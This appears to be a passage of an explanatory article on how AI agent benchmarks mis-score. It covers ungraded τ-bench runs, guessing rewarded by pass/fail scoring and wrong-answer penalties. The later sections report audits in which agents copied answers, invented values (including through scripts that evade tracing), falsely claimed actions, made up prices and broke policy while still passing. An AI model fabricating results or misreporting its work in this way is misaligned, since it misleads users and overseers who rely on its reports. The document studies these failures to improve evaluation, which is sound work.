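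The actual cause was how the conversations ended. τ-bench grades a run only after the simulated customer sends a stop signal or the agent uses a function that ends the conversation, such as a transfer to a human. The Generalist usually sent a closing message and exited. The customer often did not respond with the stop signal, so the grader never compared the databases, and HAL stored the run as a failure. The grader checked 98% of Tool-Calling's runs and 51% of the Generalist's.

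Liu replayed the agents' saved actions and applied the benchmark's own scoring rule to every run. The Generalist agent's pass rate rose from 30% to 43%, while the Tool-Calling agent's barely changed, closing the 13-point gap between them. The Generalist still trailed for seven of the nine models, though most of the gaps had narrowed to a few points.

Most of the gain came from tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing, because the correct end state is an unchanged database. On tasks that require a change, the Generalist's pass rate rose less, from 28% to 33%. This smaller gain is better evidence of ability. It came from 23 runs that HAL had stored as failures even though the agent had made the required change.

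HAL's maintainers reproduced the finding within five weeks. They now mark the Generalist's scores as lower bounds that are not directly comparable with Tool-Calling's, but they have not changed the scores.

Liu also found that the saved trajectories were unreliable. To build the correct end state, τ-bench's grader performs the answer key's actions in the same environment that the agent used, and the software added those actions to the agent's record. This affected 68% of 2,334 public airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had not called any functions, yet the record contained the whole reference solution. Anyone reading such a trajectory could credit the agent with actions that the grader performed.

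### Baselines and the share of runs graded

A few simple tests would have revealed several of these problems before publication. The first is to run an agent that does nothing. If it passes a task, the answer key should be rechecked, or the task should at least be reported separately. Running an agent that outputs everything it can find would similarly reveal text matching that is too loose. Of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, only GAIA reported a baseline of this kind, the score of a plain search engine. Zhu and colleagues also recommend running an automatic solver that carries out the reference solution, which should pass every task. If it fails one, the fault is in the key, the environment or the grader.

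Baselines reveal only the flaws that they trigger. Running a do-nothing agent would not have shown that agents could overwrite SWE-Lancer's tests. Running a reference solution doesn't show that tests are too strict, because developers wrote the tests to fit that solution and it passes them.

Liu recommends that leaderboards also publish the share of runs that they graded. Let q be the reported pass rate, with ungraded runs stored as failures, and let h be the share graded. The pass rate with every run graded must then lie between

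q and q + (1 − h).

The lower limit assumes that every ungraded run would fail, and the upper limit assumes that every one would pass. The range is about 30% to 79% for the Generalist and about 43% to 45% for Tool-Calling. The ranges overlap, so a reader who had them would have known that the published scores could not rank the two agents.

Dividing the pass rate by the share of runs graded does not reliably correct for the missing runs. For the Generalist, it would give 30/51, or about 59%, well above the 43% that Liu found by grading the missing runs. The graded runs were not a random sample. They included those in which the agent transferred the customer to a human, which is often the right response to an impossible request and leaves the database unchanged.

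When a benchmark's software changes, its developers can rescore saved runs and publish every verdict that differs. Liu rescored four files of τ²-bench runs on telecom tasks, and their scores fell by 59 to 82 points. The new software failed to recognise the type of agent in those files and rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools. It printed warnings about individual calls but still produced a score. Liu suggests that the software stop with an error when too many replayed calls give different results from the originals.

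## How pass/fail scoring rewards guessing

Even with a correct key and a matcher that makes no mistakes, pass/fail scoring gives an agent a reason to guess when it does not know the answer, because a wrong answer scores no lower than an abstention. A benchmark can remove this incentive by deducting points for wrong answers. The size of the deduction determines the probability of being right above which answering scores better, on average, than abstaining.

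### When a guess pays

Let p be the chance that the agent's best available answer is right. Under pass/fail scoring, the expected score for answering is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

Under pass/fail scoring, a wrong answer and an abstention both score 0, so a model does better on average by guessing whenever it has any chance of being right. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model that doesn't know someone's birthday. Guessing a date gives the model a 1-in-365 chance of a point that it would not have if it said "I don't know".

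Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that under pass/fail scoring some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever the agent believes about the question. They assume a finite number of plausible answers, at least one of which the grader accepts. The probabilities that the individual answers are right then add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is above zero, and giving that answer beats abstaining. When the key is hard to guess, the expected gain is very small but still positive.

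Now suppose that a wrong answer costs L points. The expected score for answering becomes

p − L(1 − p),

and answering beats abstaining when

p > L(1 − p)

p(1 + L) > L

p > L / (1 + L).

Call the right-hand side t, the threshold. Solving for L gives the penalty that produces any chosen threshold:

L = t / (1 − t).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above |
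|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1/3 | 25% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

OpenAI notes that some standardized tests have long discouraged blind guessing by deducting points for wrong answers or giving partial credit for blanks. On a four-option question worth one point, deducting 1/3 of a point for a wrong answer makes a blind guess score zero on average.

Giving partial credit for abstaining is equivalent to penalizing wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention t and a wrong answer 0. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t), which are the scores under the penalty. Both methods therefore rank agents in the same order for any given threshold t.

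### One hundred questions

Two hypothetical agents each know the answers to 40 of 100 questions. The first guesses on the other 60, getting 12 right and 48 wrong. The second abstains on all 60.

| Agent | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Pass rate | Score with penalty 1 | Score with penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 52 | 48 | 0 | 52% | 4 | −92 |
| Abstains | 40 | 0 | 60 | 40% | 40 | 40 |

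The guessing agent's pass rate is 12 points higher, although both agents know the same amount. Its users receive four false answers for every extra right one and can't tell which answers are guesses. If each wrong answer loses L points, the two agents tie when 52 − 48L = 40, which gives L = 0.25. This is the penalty for a threshold of 20%, the guessing agent's success rate when it guesses. With any larger penalty, the abstaining agent scores higher.

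### How common the rule is

Kalai and colleagues examined ten evaluations that appeared on four popular leaderboards in mid-2025, including SWE-bench, Humanity's Last Exam, and the multiple-choice tests MMLU-Pro and GPQA. Nine gave essentially no credit for answering "I don't know." The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. But "I don't know" could score only 3 or 4 there because it doesn't help the user, while a fair answer with factual errors could score 5 or 6.

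Kalai and colleagues chose this small sample for its influence, so it does not show what share of all benchmarks score this way. They also point out that the collection behind one of the leaderboards includes tests on which "I don't know" can be the correct answer. Of the ten, only SWE-bench mainly tests agents. But the leaderboards that developers quote when they release a model affect incentives more than the many tests that few people read.

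Humanity's Last Exam also reports a calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues explain why this doesn't measure how often a model gives false answers. A model that always gives 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero if all its answers are wrong, and the largest possible error if they are all right.

### Two models on SimpleQA

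Two OpenAI models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini, behave much like the invented agents. Kalai and colleagues ran both on SimpleQA, first with the ordinary prompt and then with an instruction to always make a best guess.

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, ordinary prompt | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, ordinary prompt | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
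| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

With the ordinary prompt, o4-mini answers more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini but also gives more than three times as many wrong answers. OpenAI's earlier figures for the same comparison differ somewhat but show the same pattern, with o4-mini at 24% right and 75% wrong and GPT-5-mini at 22% right and 26% wrong.

When GPT-5-mini was told to guess, the share of questions it answered rose by about 62 percentage points, with right answers adding 5.8 points and wrong answers 55.9. Only about 9% of the added answers were right, compared with 43% of those it gave without the instruction. GPT-5-mini had therefore mostly been right to abstain, but the accuracy score counted its abstentions against it.

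A very small penalty is enough to reverse the ranking under the ordinary prompt. GPT-5-mini scores higher if

16.0 − 20.8L > 20.6 − 76.8L,

which holds for any L above about 0.08. A reader who thinks that a false answer is even a tenth of a point worse than no answer should prefer GPT-5-mini. With a penalty of 1, though, both models score below zero, so a program that always abstained would beat them.

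### Stating the penalty in the prompt

An agent can adjust to a penalty only if it is told about it. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, in which each question states how the grader will score right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. With a 1-point penalty for wrong answers, for example, the prompt would include an instruction to abstain if the model is less than 50% likely to be correct. Most benchmarks use closed rubrics, which leave the scoring rule unstated.

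They tested whether open rubrics would make a method for reducing false answers look better or worse. The method has a model answer a question twice and then judge whether its two answers are consistent. If they are, it submits the first, and otherwise it abstains. In February 2026 they tried this on all of SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. (A description of the experiment's code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper*, lists GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.)

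The first table shows the results under a closed rubric. The paper gives accuracy and the score with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. The difference between them is the share of wrong answers, to within a point because of rounding.

| Model | Right, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
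| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

For every model, the check removed more wrong answers than right ones but lowered accuracy, so a developer who judged it by accuracy would reject it.

Kalai and colleagues then stated the rule in the prompt, with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The next table gives the average score per question with a penalty of 1.

| Model | Penalty not stated | Penalty stated | Penalty stated, with the check |
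|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the penalty helped every model before any check, most of all Grok 4. With an open rubric, the check also improved every model's score at every penalty. Kalai and colleagues changed the procedure at penalty 0, where models were told never to abstain. When a model's two answers disagreed, it chose the better one instead of abstaining. This improved accuracy by one or two points, but the method differs from the one that lowered accuracy under the closed rubric.

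With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check. They abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but still answered too many questions they were likely to get wrong. The experiment does not rank the models fairly, because Kalai and colleagues used default settings and did not equalise cost. It also covers only short questions that a model answers directly, so it does not show how an agent would respond to a stated penalty after an hour of searching.

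### What is proved and what is not

The proof about guessing shows which response maximises a score, but it doesn't explain why models give false answers, which researchers call hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues make a separate argument about where hallucinations come from, starting with pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text.

Their argument compares producing a valid statement with recognising one. Any language model can also serve as a classifier: give it a statement, and accept the statement as valid if the model assigns it a high enough probability. If the model's probabilities are too poor to separate valid statements from errors, it will also produce errors when it writes. For a calibrated model, they show that roughly

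error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when classifying.

Calibration here means, loosely, that the model gives likely-looking statements as much total probability as they have in the training text.

Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that would help a classifier, so a model that has not seen a person's birthday can only guess it. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that the rate of false answers is at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The link comes from Alan Turing's method, which uses the share of items seen exactly once to estimate how much remains unseen. Country capitals appear many times, and models seldom get them wrong. The result holds even if the training text has no errors and includes many abstentions.

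It applies to pretrained models, but developers train them further before release. OpenAI says hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents this account alongside two others. One is a 2024 proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. The other concerns training on human ratings, which tend to favour replies that agree with the rater. Such training could produce confident false answers even if every benchmark penalised them.

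The explanation for why hallucinations persist after this further training is that guessing raises accuracy, developers choose models and methods by accuracy, and released models therefore guess. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing raises accuracy. Santosh Vempala, a co-author, told an audience that the work was "entirely theoretical" (Vempala, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*), and the 2026 version added the experiment with the consistency check. The experiment shows that a useful method can look bad on accuracy. This supports the claim about how developers choose, but it doesn't show that any developer rejected a method for that reason.

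GPT-5-mini is evidence against a strong version of the third step. OpenAI released it even though it abstained on more than half of SimpleQA and had lower accuracy than its predecessor, so developers can't be choosing which models to release on accuracy alone. OpenAI also writes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". A direct test would train copies of one model on the same data, penalise wrong answers in only some of them, and compare how often each copy guesses on new questions. The case for changing the scoring rule doesn't depend on the result of this test, because a pass rate misranks the two invented agents regardless of why one of them guesses.

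### Scoring only the attempted questions

Accuracy on attempted questions leaves abstentions out of the denominator. By this measure, the guessing agent in the example scores 52% (52/100) and the abstaining agent scores 100% (40/40). But an agent that answered one easy question correctly and abstained on the other 99 would also score 100%, so the measure is useful only alongside the share of questions the agent attempted.

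SimpleQA's developers proposed a compromise that combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted ones, using the same F1 formula that text matchers apply to shared words. If an agent attempts a of n questions and gets c right, the formula simplifies to

F = 2c / (n + a).

The abstaining agent scores 80/140, or 57%, and the guessing agent 104/200, or 52%, so this measure ranks them sensibly. It still contains a threshold, though a hidden one. One more answer with chance p of being right raises F only if

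(c + p) / (n + a + 1) > c / (n + a),

which simplifies to p > F/2. An agent with an F of 80% gains from answers that are more than 40% likely to be right, and one with an F of 20% gains from any above 10%. The rule is therefore most tolerant of guessing by the weakest agents, which have the most questions to guess on.

### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, a knowledge benchmark from the company Artificial Analysis, penalizes wrong answers in its main score. The index runs from −100 to 100, adding a point for a right answer, deducting a point for a wrong one and leaving the score unchanged for an abstention. Answering therefore raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above 50%.

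The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right. According to Live in the Future, a website that covers technology, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 57% accuracy at its release in April 2026, the highest on the benchmark up to then, and a hallucination rate of nearly nine in ten. These figures imply that about 38% of its answers were wrong and that its index was a little under 20. If it had abstained wherever it was wrong, its index would have been 57.

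The figures don't support the conclusion in Live in the Future that the highest-scoring models are those most willing to bluff, rather than those that know the most. If 9% of GPT-5.5's guesses were right, as with GPT-5-mini's added answers on SimpleQA, then per hundred questions it would have made about 4 lucky guesses alongside its 38 wrong answers, and its other 53 right answers would reflect knowledge.

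The hallucination rate is also easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either gets wrong or leaves blank. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right, gets 9 wrong and leaves 1 blank has a rate of 90%. A model that gets 20 right, gets 40 wrong and leaves 40 blank has a rate of 50%, although it gives more than four times as many wrong answers. A user also needs to know how often the model fails to give the right answer.

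### Credit only for repeated success

Requiring an agent to pass every trial, as τ-bench's pass^k does, also reduces the value of guessing. If an agent draws a new guess each time with a 20% chance of being right, the chance of five passes in a row is

0.2⁵ = 0.00032,

or about 1 in 3,000. The opposite rule, pass@k, gives credit if any of k attempts succeeds. Under it, the same guess earns credit with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

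In the example with 100 questions, five repetitions would reduce the guesser's expected passes from 52 to about 40.02, almost equal to the abstaining agent's 40. But the scoring would still make no distinction between misleading users and admitting ignorance on the 60 questions where the two agents differ.

The calculation also assumes that the guesses are independent, but an agent may make the same guess every time. If that guess has a 20% chance of being right, the agent has a 20% chance of passing all five trials, the same as its chance of passing one.

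Asking an agent the same question repeatedly does not, by itself, expose a consistent false belief. Suppose an agent wrongly believes that a museum wing opened in 1986 and gives that date in all five trials. Someone without the key sees five identical answers, as they would if the agent knew the correct date. Checking the first answer against the key reveals the mistake, and the other four add no information. If the key contains the same mistake, the agent passes all five trials.

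Some wrong answers change when a question is repeated, while others stay the same. When OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot for Kalai's birthday, it gave three different wrong dates, so repeating the question would expose the error. In the experiment with the consistency check, wrong answers remained on 9% of all questions for Gemini 3 Pro and 20% for Claude Opus 4.5, about two thirds of Claude's original share. In most of these cases, the model's two answers agreed. The check compared only two answers per question and relied on the model's own judgment of whether they agreed, so more repetitions might expose some of the remaining errors.

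Google DeepMind released the largest recent test of repeated success on 24 November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 prompts that most people would find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four closely related variants. The strictest measure requires a model to succeed consistently across repeated runs and variants.

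The top five of the 18 models tested were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. They passed every family when one success in four attempts was enough, but when they had to succeed consistently, they passed an average of 85.8% of families, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points, and visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

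Part of the drop comes from requiring repeated success, since a model with an independent 97% chance of success on each attempt would pass four in a row only 89% of the time. The scores also don't show how often models fail at easy questions in general, because of how the prompts were selected. Each family started from a seed prompt on which at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries, and reviewers kept only seeds on which a failure would look absurd.

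Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the top score, ahead of GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Astra missed 7.6%, which Rojas interprets as failing about one in thirteen easy questions. But the 7.6% is a share of question families, and a model can lose a family by failing only one of its variants.

Kelly and colleagues restricted the exam to single-turn tasks so that the results would reflect the model and not its tools. Repeating tasks takes much longer with agents. Five runs of an hour-long task take five hours, so a benchmark that runs each task several times may have to include fewer tasks.

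### Objections to penalties

Pass/fail scoring implicitly sets the penalty for a wrong answer to zero, so a false answer counts as no worse than an honest abstention. Few users would choose that value, though any particular penalty looks arbitrary. Kalai and colleagues agree that the right penalty depends on the situation, since an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than a wrong figure for an elevator's capacity. The choice can also change a ranking. Under the closed rubric, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest accuracy of the four models, but with a penalty of 1 it moved ahead of GPT-5 and Grok 4. If a benchmark publishes the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, readers can choose their own penalty and calculate the score.

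High penalties can also reward too much abstention. With a penalty of 3, a program that always abstained would have beaten all four models without the check, much as an agent that does nothing passes τ-bench's impossible tasks. That result may be accurate for someone who loses three times as much from an error as they gain from a right answer, but it is useless for most purposes. At that penalty, an agent with a 70% chance of being right on each of 100 questions should abstain on all of them, which avoids 30 wrong answers but withholds 70 right ones. Reporting results at several penalties, including zero, keeps a program that always abstains from looking capable, because it scores zero even when errors carry no penalty.

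For agents, a penalty for wrong answers also changes the value of further work. Suppose more searching would raise an agent's chance of being right from 50% to 90%. Without a penalty, the search adds 0.4 to its expected score. With a penalty of 3, the agent would abstain at 50% and score 0, but at 90% it would answer and expect 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.6, so the search adds 0.6. A search that raised its chance from 20% to 60% would add 0.4 without a penalty but nothing with one, because the agent would still be below the 75% threshold for answering. A high penalty therefore encourages agents to verify answers they are close to establishing and to give up on the rest.

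The most serious objection to open rubrics is that they may measure how well a model follows the prompt. An instruction raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 16.0% to 21.8% without changing what the model knew. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that closed rubrics better reflect ordinary use, since people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model that abstains sensibly when a prompt mentions a penalty might still guess confidently when the prompt doesn't mention one.

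Testing a model at several penalties can partly show whether it can identify its doubtful answers or is only following instructions to abstain. In either case it will abstain more as the penalty rises, but its accuracy on attempted questions will rise only if it drops the doubtful answers first. Measuring what a model does when no penalty is stated would require running the closed version of the benchmark as well and counting the wrong answers.

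A penalty for wrong answers also requires a matcher that can recognise an abstention. SimpleQA's judge has a label for abstentions, but an exact-match program can detect one only if the prompt prescribes a fixed phrase. Answers such as "probably 1987" fall between right, wrong and abstained, the three categories that Kalai and colleagues use and describe as deliberately simple.

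## Passes reached without the required work

An agent can pass by guessing the answer, remembering it, or finding a page that contains the solution. Better answer keys and matchers don't prevent these passes, so researchers have to examine how the agent reached its answer. Several groups published audits of this kind in 2026.

### Routes to an unsupported pass

The table lists the main routes, using the invented question about the year in which a museum wing opened.

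| Route | What the agent does | Legitimate if |
|---|---|---|
| Lucky guess | Picks 1987 from several plausible years | Never |
| Recall | Remembers the year from its training data | The task tests knowledge |
| Published solution | Finds a page that answers this exact question | The task is to find existing answers |
| Copied value | Repeats a year that the prompt happens to mention | The task allows the agent to use it |
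| Invented value | Writes a made-up archive record dated 1987 | Never |

A guess or an invented value can match the answer key by chance. Unlike with a guess, the agent presents an invented value as the result of work it never did, such as a search or a calculation.

Whether recall is legitimate depends on the task. SimpleQA tests recall of facts, but in a test of archival research, recalling the answer skips the research. The source of the remembered answer also matters. A model that learned the year from a history of the museum can probably answer similar questions about other museums. If it learned the year from a leaked copy of the answer key, its score overstates how well it would do on new questions, even in a test of knowledge.

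Agents can also come across an answer during the run. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (Luo and Peng, 2026) measured how much such an answer affects scores, using 135 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. Agents answered each question under three conditions. In the first, they had only the benchmark's intended sources. In the second, one source also stated the correct answer. In the third, the same source instead stated a wrong answer of the same type and about the same length.

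The three models tested scored 19.1 to 25.9 percentage points higher when the added answer was correct than when it was wrong. The two versions of the source differed only in that answer, so extra reading material can't explain the gap. But the gap combines the help from a correct answer with the harm from a wrong one, so it doesn't show how much a leaked answer inflates a score. Qwen2.5-32B led the smaller Qwen2.5-14B by 5.0 points with the intended sources, but the two scored about the same when both could see the correct answer, which hid their difference in ability. Luo and Peng planted the answers themselves and tested fairly small models, so their results don't show how often agents find answers on ordinary benchmarks.

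### The share of passes that an agent never checked

Suppose an agent checks its answer on a share c of the tasks and is then right with probability a. On the other tasks it guesses or relies on memory, and is right with probability g. Then

pass rate = ca + (1 − c)g,

and the share of its passes that it never checked is

(1 − c)g / (ca + (1 − c)g).

If an agent checks its answers on 60% of tasks, it might get 90% of those right and 30% of the rest. The checked tasks then add 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 to the pass rate, and the unchecked tasks add 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. The pass rate is 66%, and the agent did not check its answer in 0.12/0.66, or about 18%, of the passes.

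The next table changes only how often the unchecked answers are right.

| Unchecked answers that are right | Pass rate | Share of passes that are unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58% | 7% |
| 30% | 66% | 18% |
| 60% | 78% | 31% |
| 90% | 90% | 40% |

An agent with a better memory gets a higher pass rate, but a larger share of its passes is unchecked. In the last row, its unchecked answers are as reliable as its checked ones. The unchecked passes are still a problem for a benchmark that is supposed to measure research or calculation, because 40% of the passes involved neither.

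The pass rate alone can't reveal this share, so someone has to read the trajectories or have a program search them.

### Four checks on a recorded pass

The most detailed attempt to do this is the auditing system by Sediqin and colleagues. They tested it mainly on Agents' Last Exam (ALE), a benchmark of long professional tasks that scripts grade against reference results from experts. Five models each attempted 108 tasks once. The system then applied four checks, without changing the benchmark's own score:

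1. It runs the benchmark's grader again on the saved output. A recorded pass fails this check if the grader now returns anything less than a full pass, or if the system can't run the grader offline.
2. It traces each answer value to its source in the trajectory.
3. It compares the agent's closing claim with the result of the repeated grading.
4. It has the agent do the task five more times and tests whether the scores all fall in the same band: pass, partial or fail.

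For the second check, the system uses the answer key to identify the answer values in the output. It looks for each value in the output of commands the agent ran, in the prompt and files the agent read, and in text the agent typed. A value found in command output counts as computed. If a value isn't there, the system tries to determine whether a script produced it or the agent typed it in. For large tables, it traces the whole file instead of each number.

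The system also searches the agent's messages for admissions of copying or of typing in a fixed answer, but an admission alone is not enough for a verdict against the agent. Cases that remain unclear go to a majority vote by a model judge, GPT-5.5. The judge also checks whether the task required a computation. If the task allowed a direct answer, the judge clears the value, since the agent may legitimately have recalled it.

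The third check uses a text-pattern search to find claims of success, then compares them with the repeated grading. Detecting a false claim therefore doesn't depend on a judge's impression of the closing message, which misled the judges in Advani's experiments. A judge then decides how serious each false claim is, and a run fails only if a concrete defect, such as a missing file, lies behind the claim. The first and third checks are not independent, because both rely on the same repeated grading.

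GPT-5.6 Sol got full marks on a task about annotating genetic variants. The grader gave the same result when the system reran it, and the agent's claim of success was consistent with that result. But the prompt stated the value that the agent was supposed to compute, and the system found that the agent had copied it. In five repeats, the agent scored 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0. This pass failed the second and fourth checks.

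Claude Sonnet 4.6 got full marks on a task about pricing options. The system traced all 60 credited values to executed code or to files that the agent had read. The pass also cleared every other check: the grader confirmed it, the closing claim was accurate, and all five repeats scored 1.

### Results on two benchmarks

The table shows the ALE results. The middle column covers passes among the 97 tasks whose graders the system could run offline. The last column covers recorded passes among 50 tasks that every model repeated five times.

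| Model | Passes without traceable computation | Passes that cleared all four checks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 of 22 | 8 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3 of 16 | 1 of 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 6 of 19 | 4 of 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10 of 21 | 2 of 18 |
| All | 23 of 93 | 19 of 84 |

About a quarter of the passes in the middle column had no traceable computation behind them. The rates for individual models are uncertain because each model had so few passes. The 95% interval is about 1% to 22% for Claude Opus 5 and 28% to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These intervals don't overlap, so the difference between the two models is probably real, though its size is unclear. The intervals in the last column do overlap, and Sediqin and colleagues don't use that column to rank the models.

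In public leaderboard runs on the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, 76 of 180 recorded passes (42%) cleared all four checks, compared with 23% on ALE.

It would be a mistake to conclude that agents faked 77% of their passes on ALE and 58% on Terminal-Bench. A pass can fail any of the checks, for very different reasons:

| Check | Passes that failed on ALE (of 84) | Passes that failed on Terminal-Bench (of 180) |
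|---|---|---|
| Running the grader again | 34 | 24 |
| Tracing the answer | 31 | 19 |
| Comparing the closing claim | 7 | 12 |
| Repeating the task | 20 | 68 |
| At least one check | 65 | 104 |

On ALE, the system found a copied or untraceable answer in 22 of the 31 passes that failed the tracing check. The check was inconclusive for the other 9, usually because there were no answer values to trace, and the system counted them as failures. Of the 34 passes that failed the first check, 10 failed because the system couldn't run the task's grader offline. The agent may have done nothing wrong in any of those inconclusive or ungraded cases.

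On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason for rejecting a pass was instability. Regrading removed 24 passes, and the repeats removed another 66 as unstable. The other two checks rejected at most 31 passes, 14 of which had survived both regrading and the repeats. At most 17 could therefore be among the 66, so at least 49 passes were rejected for instability alone.

A pass can be legitimate even if the agent cannot repeat it reliably. Among Claude Opus 5.5's passes that failed the fourth check on Terminal-Bench, the agent succeeded in about 2.7 of five runs on average. An agent that does the required work but succeeds in only three of five runs is unreliable, and scoring by repeated success would also lower its score for that reason.

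The fourth check can also clear a pass that it should flag, because it compares the repeats only with each other and not with the recorded score. One of the 19 ALE passes that cleared all four checks was a Gemini run that was recorded with full marks but scored zero on all five repeats. If the repeats also had to match the recorded score, 18 of the 84 passes would clear all four checks.

Three newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5, gave similar results. Only 10 of their 49 recorded passes on ALE cleared every check, which brings the total for all eight models to 29 of 133, or 22%. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate of untraceable answers, at 6 of 97 tasks, but 12 of its 20 recorded passes were unstable, so it would rate much better for honest work than for dependable results.

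### How far the tracing check can be trusted

Most verdicts on untraceable answers depend on the model judge, including 78% to 100% of those on ALE, depending on the model being tested. Sediqin and colleagues checked all 14 such verdicts for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and all 49 for GPT-5.6 Sol by hand, and confirmed every one. They did not do the same for the other three models. The overall result depends less on the judge, because the first and fourth checks alone rejected 50 of the 65 failed passes on ALE.

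To measure how many invented values the system misses, the researchers inserted the correct answer into runs that it had cleared. The system flagged 36 of the 38 insertions that no code accounted for, but only 2 of the 45 that executed code had written. Those 45 values appeared in command output, which the system treats as a source of computed results. An agent that invents a number and has a script print it will therefore usually escape detection, so the counts in the table may be too low.

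The counts may also include some legitimate work. Precise values are hard to guess, so chance can't easily explain why so many invented values would match the key. The agent may instead have remembered some of the values, worked them out without running code, or guessed them on tasks where guessing is easy. "No traceable computation" accurately describes all of these cases. Sediqin and colleagues label most of them "fabricated", which suggests more than the evidence can show, though they state that this verdict doesn't establish an intent to cheat.

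On Terminal-Bench, the system found copied or untraceable answers less often, in 4.5% to 12.1% of runs depending on the model, but these rates have a similar limitation. Many of the tasks ask for working code, so there are few answer values to trace. The check would not detect code that an agent wrote only to satisfy the tests.

### Correct results that break the rules

Tracing an answer establishes where it came from, but an agent can do genuine work and still behave unacceptably. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, examined this on τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that compares databases. They call a pass a corrupt success if the benchmark accepts the outcome but the agent failed at least one of six conditions:

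- its actions followed the company's policy;
- it described the policy accurately;
- it had carried out the actions that it claimed;
- it reported prices, dates and other data accurately;
- it respected the customer's stated wishes;
- it answered the customer's questions, or explained why it could not.

Each condition scores 1 or 0. Multiplying the benchmark's score by all six condition scores gives a stricter score, which is 1 only when the agent passed and met every condition. GPT-5, acting as judge, received the policy, the task's answer key and the whole conversation. The agents attempted each task four times.

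| Model | Retail, original → stricter | Airline, original → stricter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% → 58% | 60% → 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% → 27% | 48% → 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% → 16% | 40% → 9% |

From these scores, the share of passes that were corrupt ranged from 27% for GPT-5 to 78% for Mistral-Large-3. Mistral-Large-3 had passed more retail tasks than Kimi-K2-Thinking, but the stricter score reversed their order. Mistral-Large-3 often made up prices, confirmation numbers and flight details.

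Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline passes that the judge had flagged as corrupt and agreed with about 94% to 95% of the verdicts for each model, so the judge seldom flagged a pass wrongly. Their review doesn't measure how many violations the judge missed, because they did not give the passes it cleared the same reading.

The reported rates also depend on treating every violation alike. An agent loses the pass whether it misstates a minor rule or cancels a flight against the policy. The 78% figure for Mistral-Large-3 therefore means that most of its airline passes contained some violation, which could be trivial or serious. Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by risk in future work.

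A few passes resulted from a flaw in the benchmark's simulated customer, which sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message. The agent therefore never carried out the action but still passed.

### Passes that the records can't confirm

An audit also depends on what the benchmark saved. Gao and Zhou's *Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?* (2026) examines whether the stored records are enough to tell that the claimed outcome occurred. For each task, a checklist lists what the benchmark's own definition of success requires. Each run is then labeled according to whether the records support success, contradict it, or are insufficient to decide.

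As with the τ-bench runs the grader skipped, counting all unknown outcomes as failures gives a lower limit for the true success rate, and counting them all as successes gives an upper limit.

| Benchmark | Reported score | Range the records support | Unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone tasks) | 61.0% | 15.9–65.9% | 50.0% |
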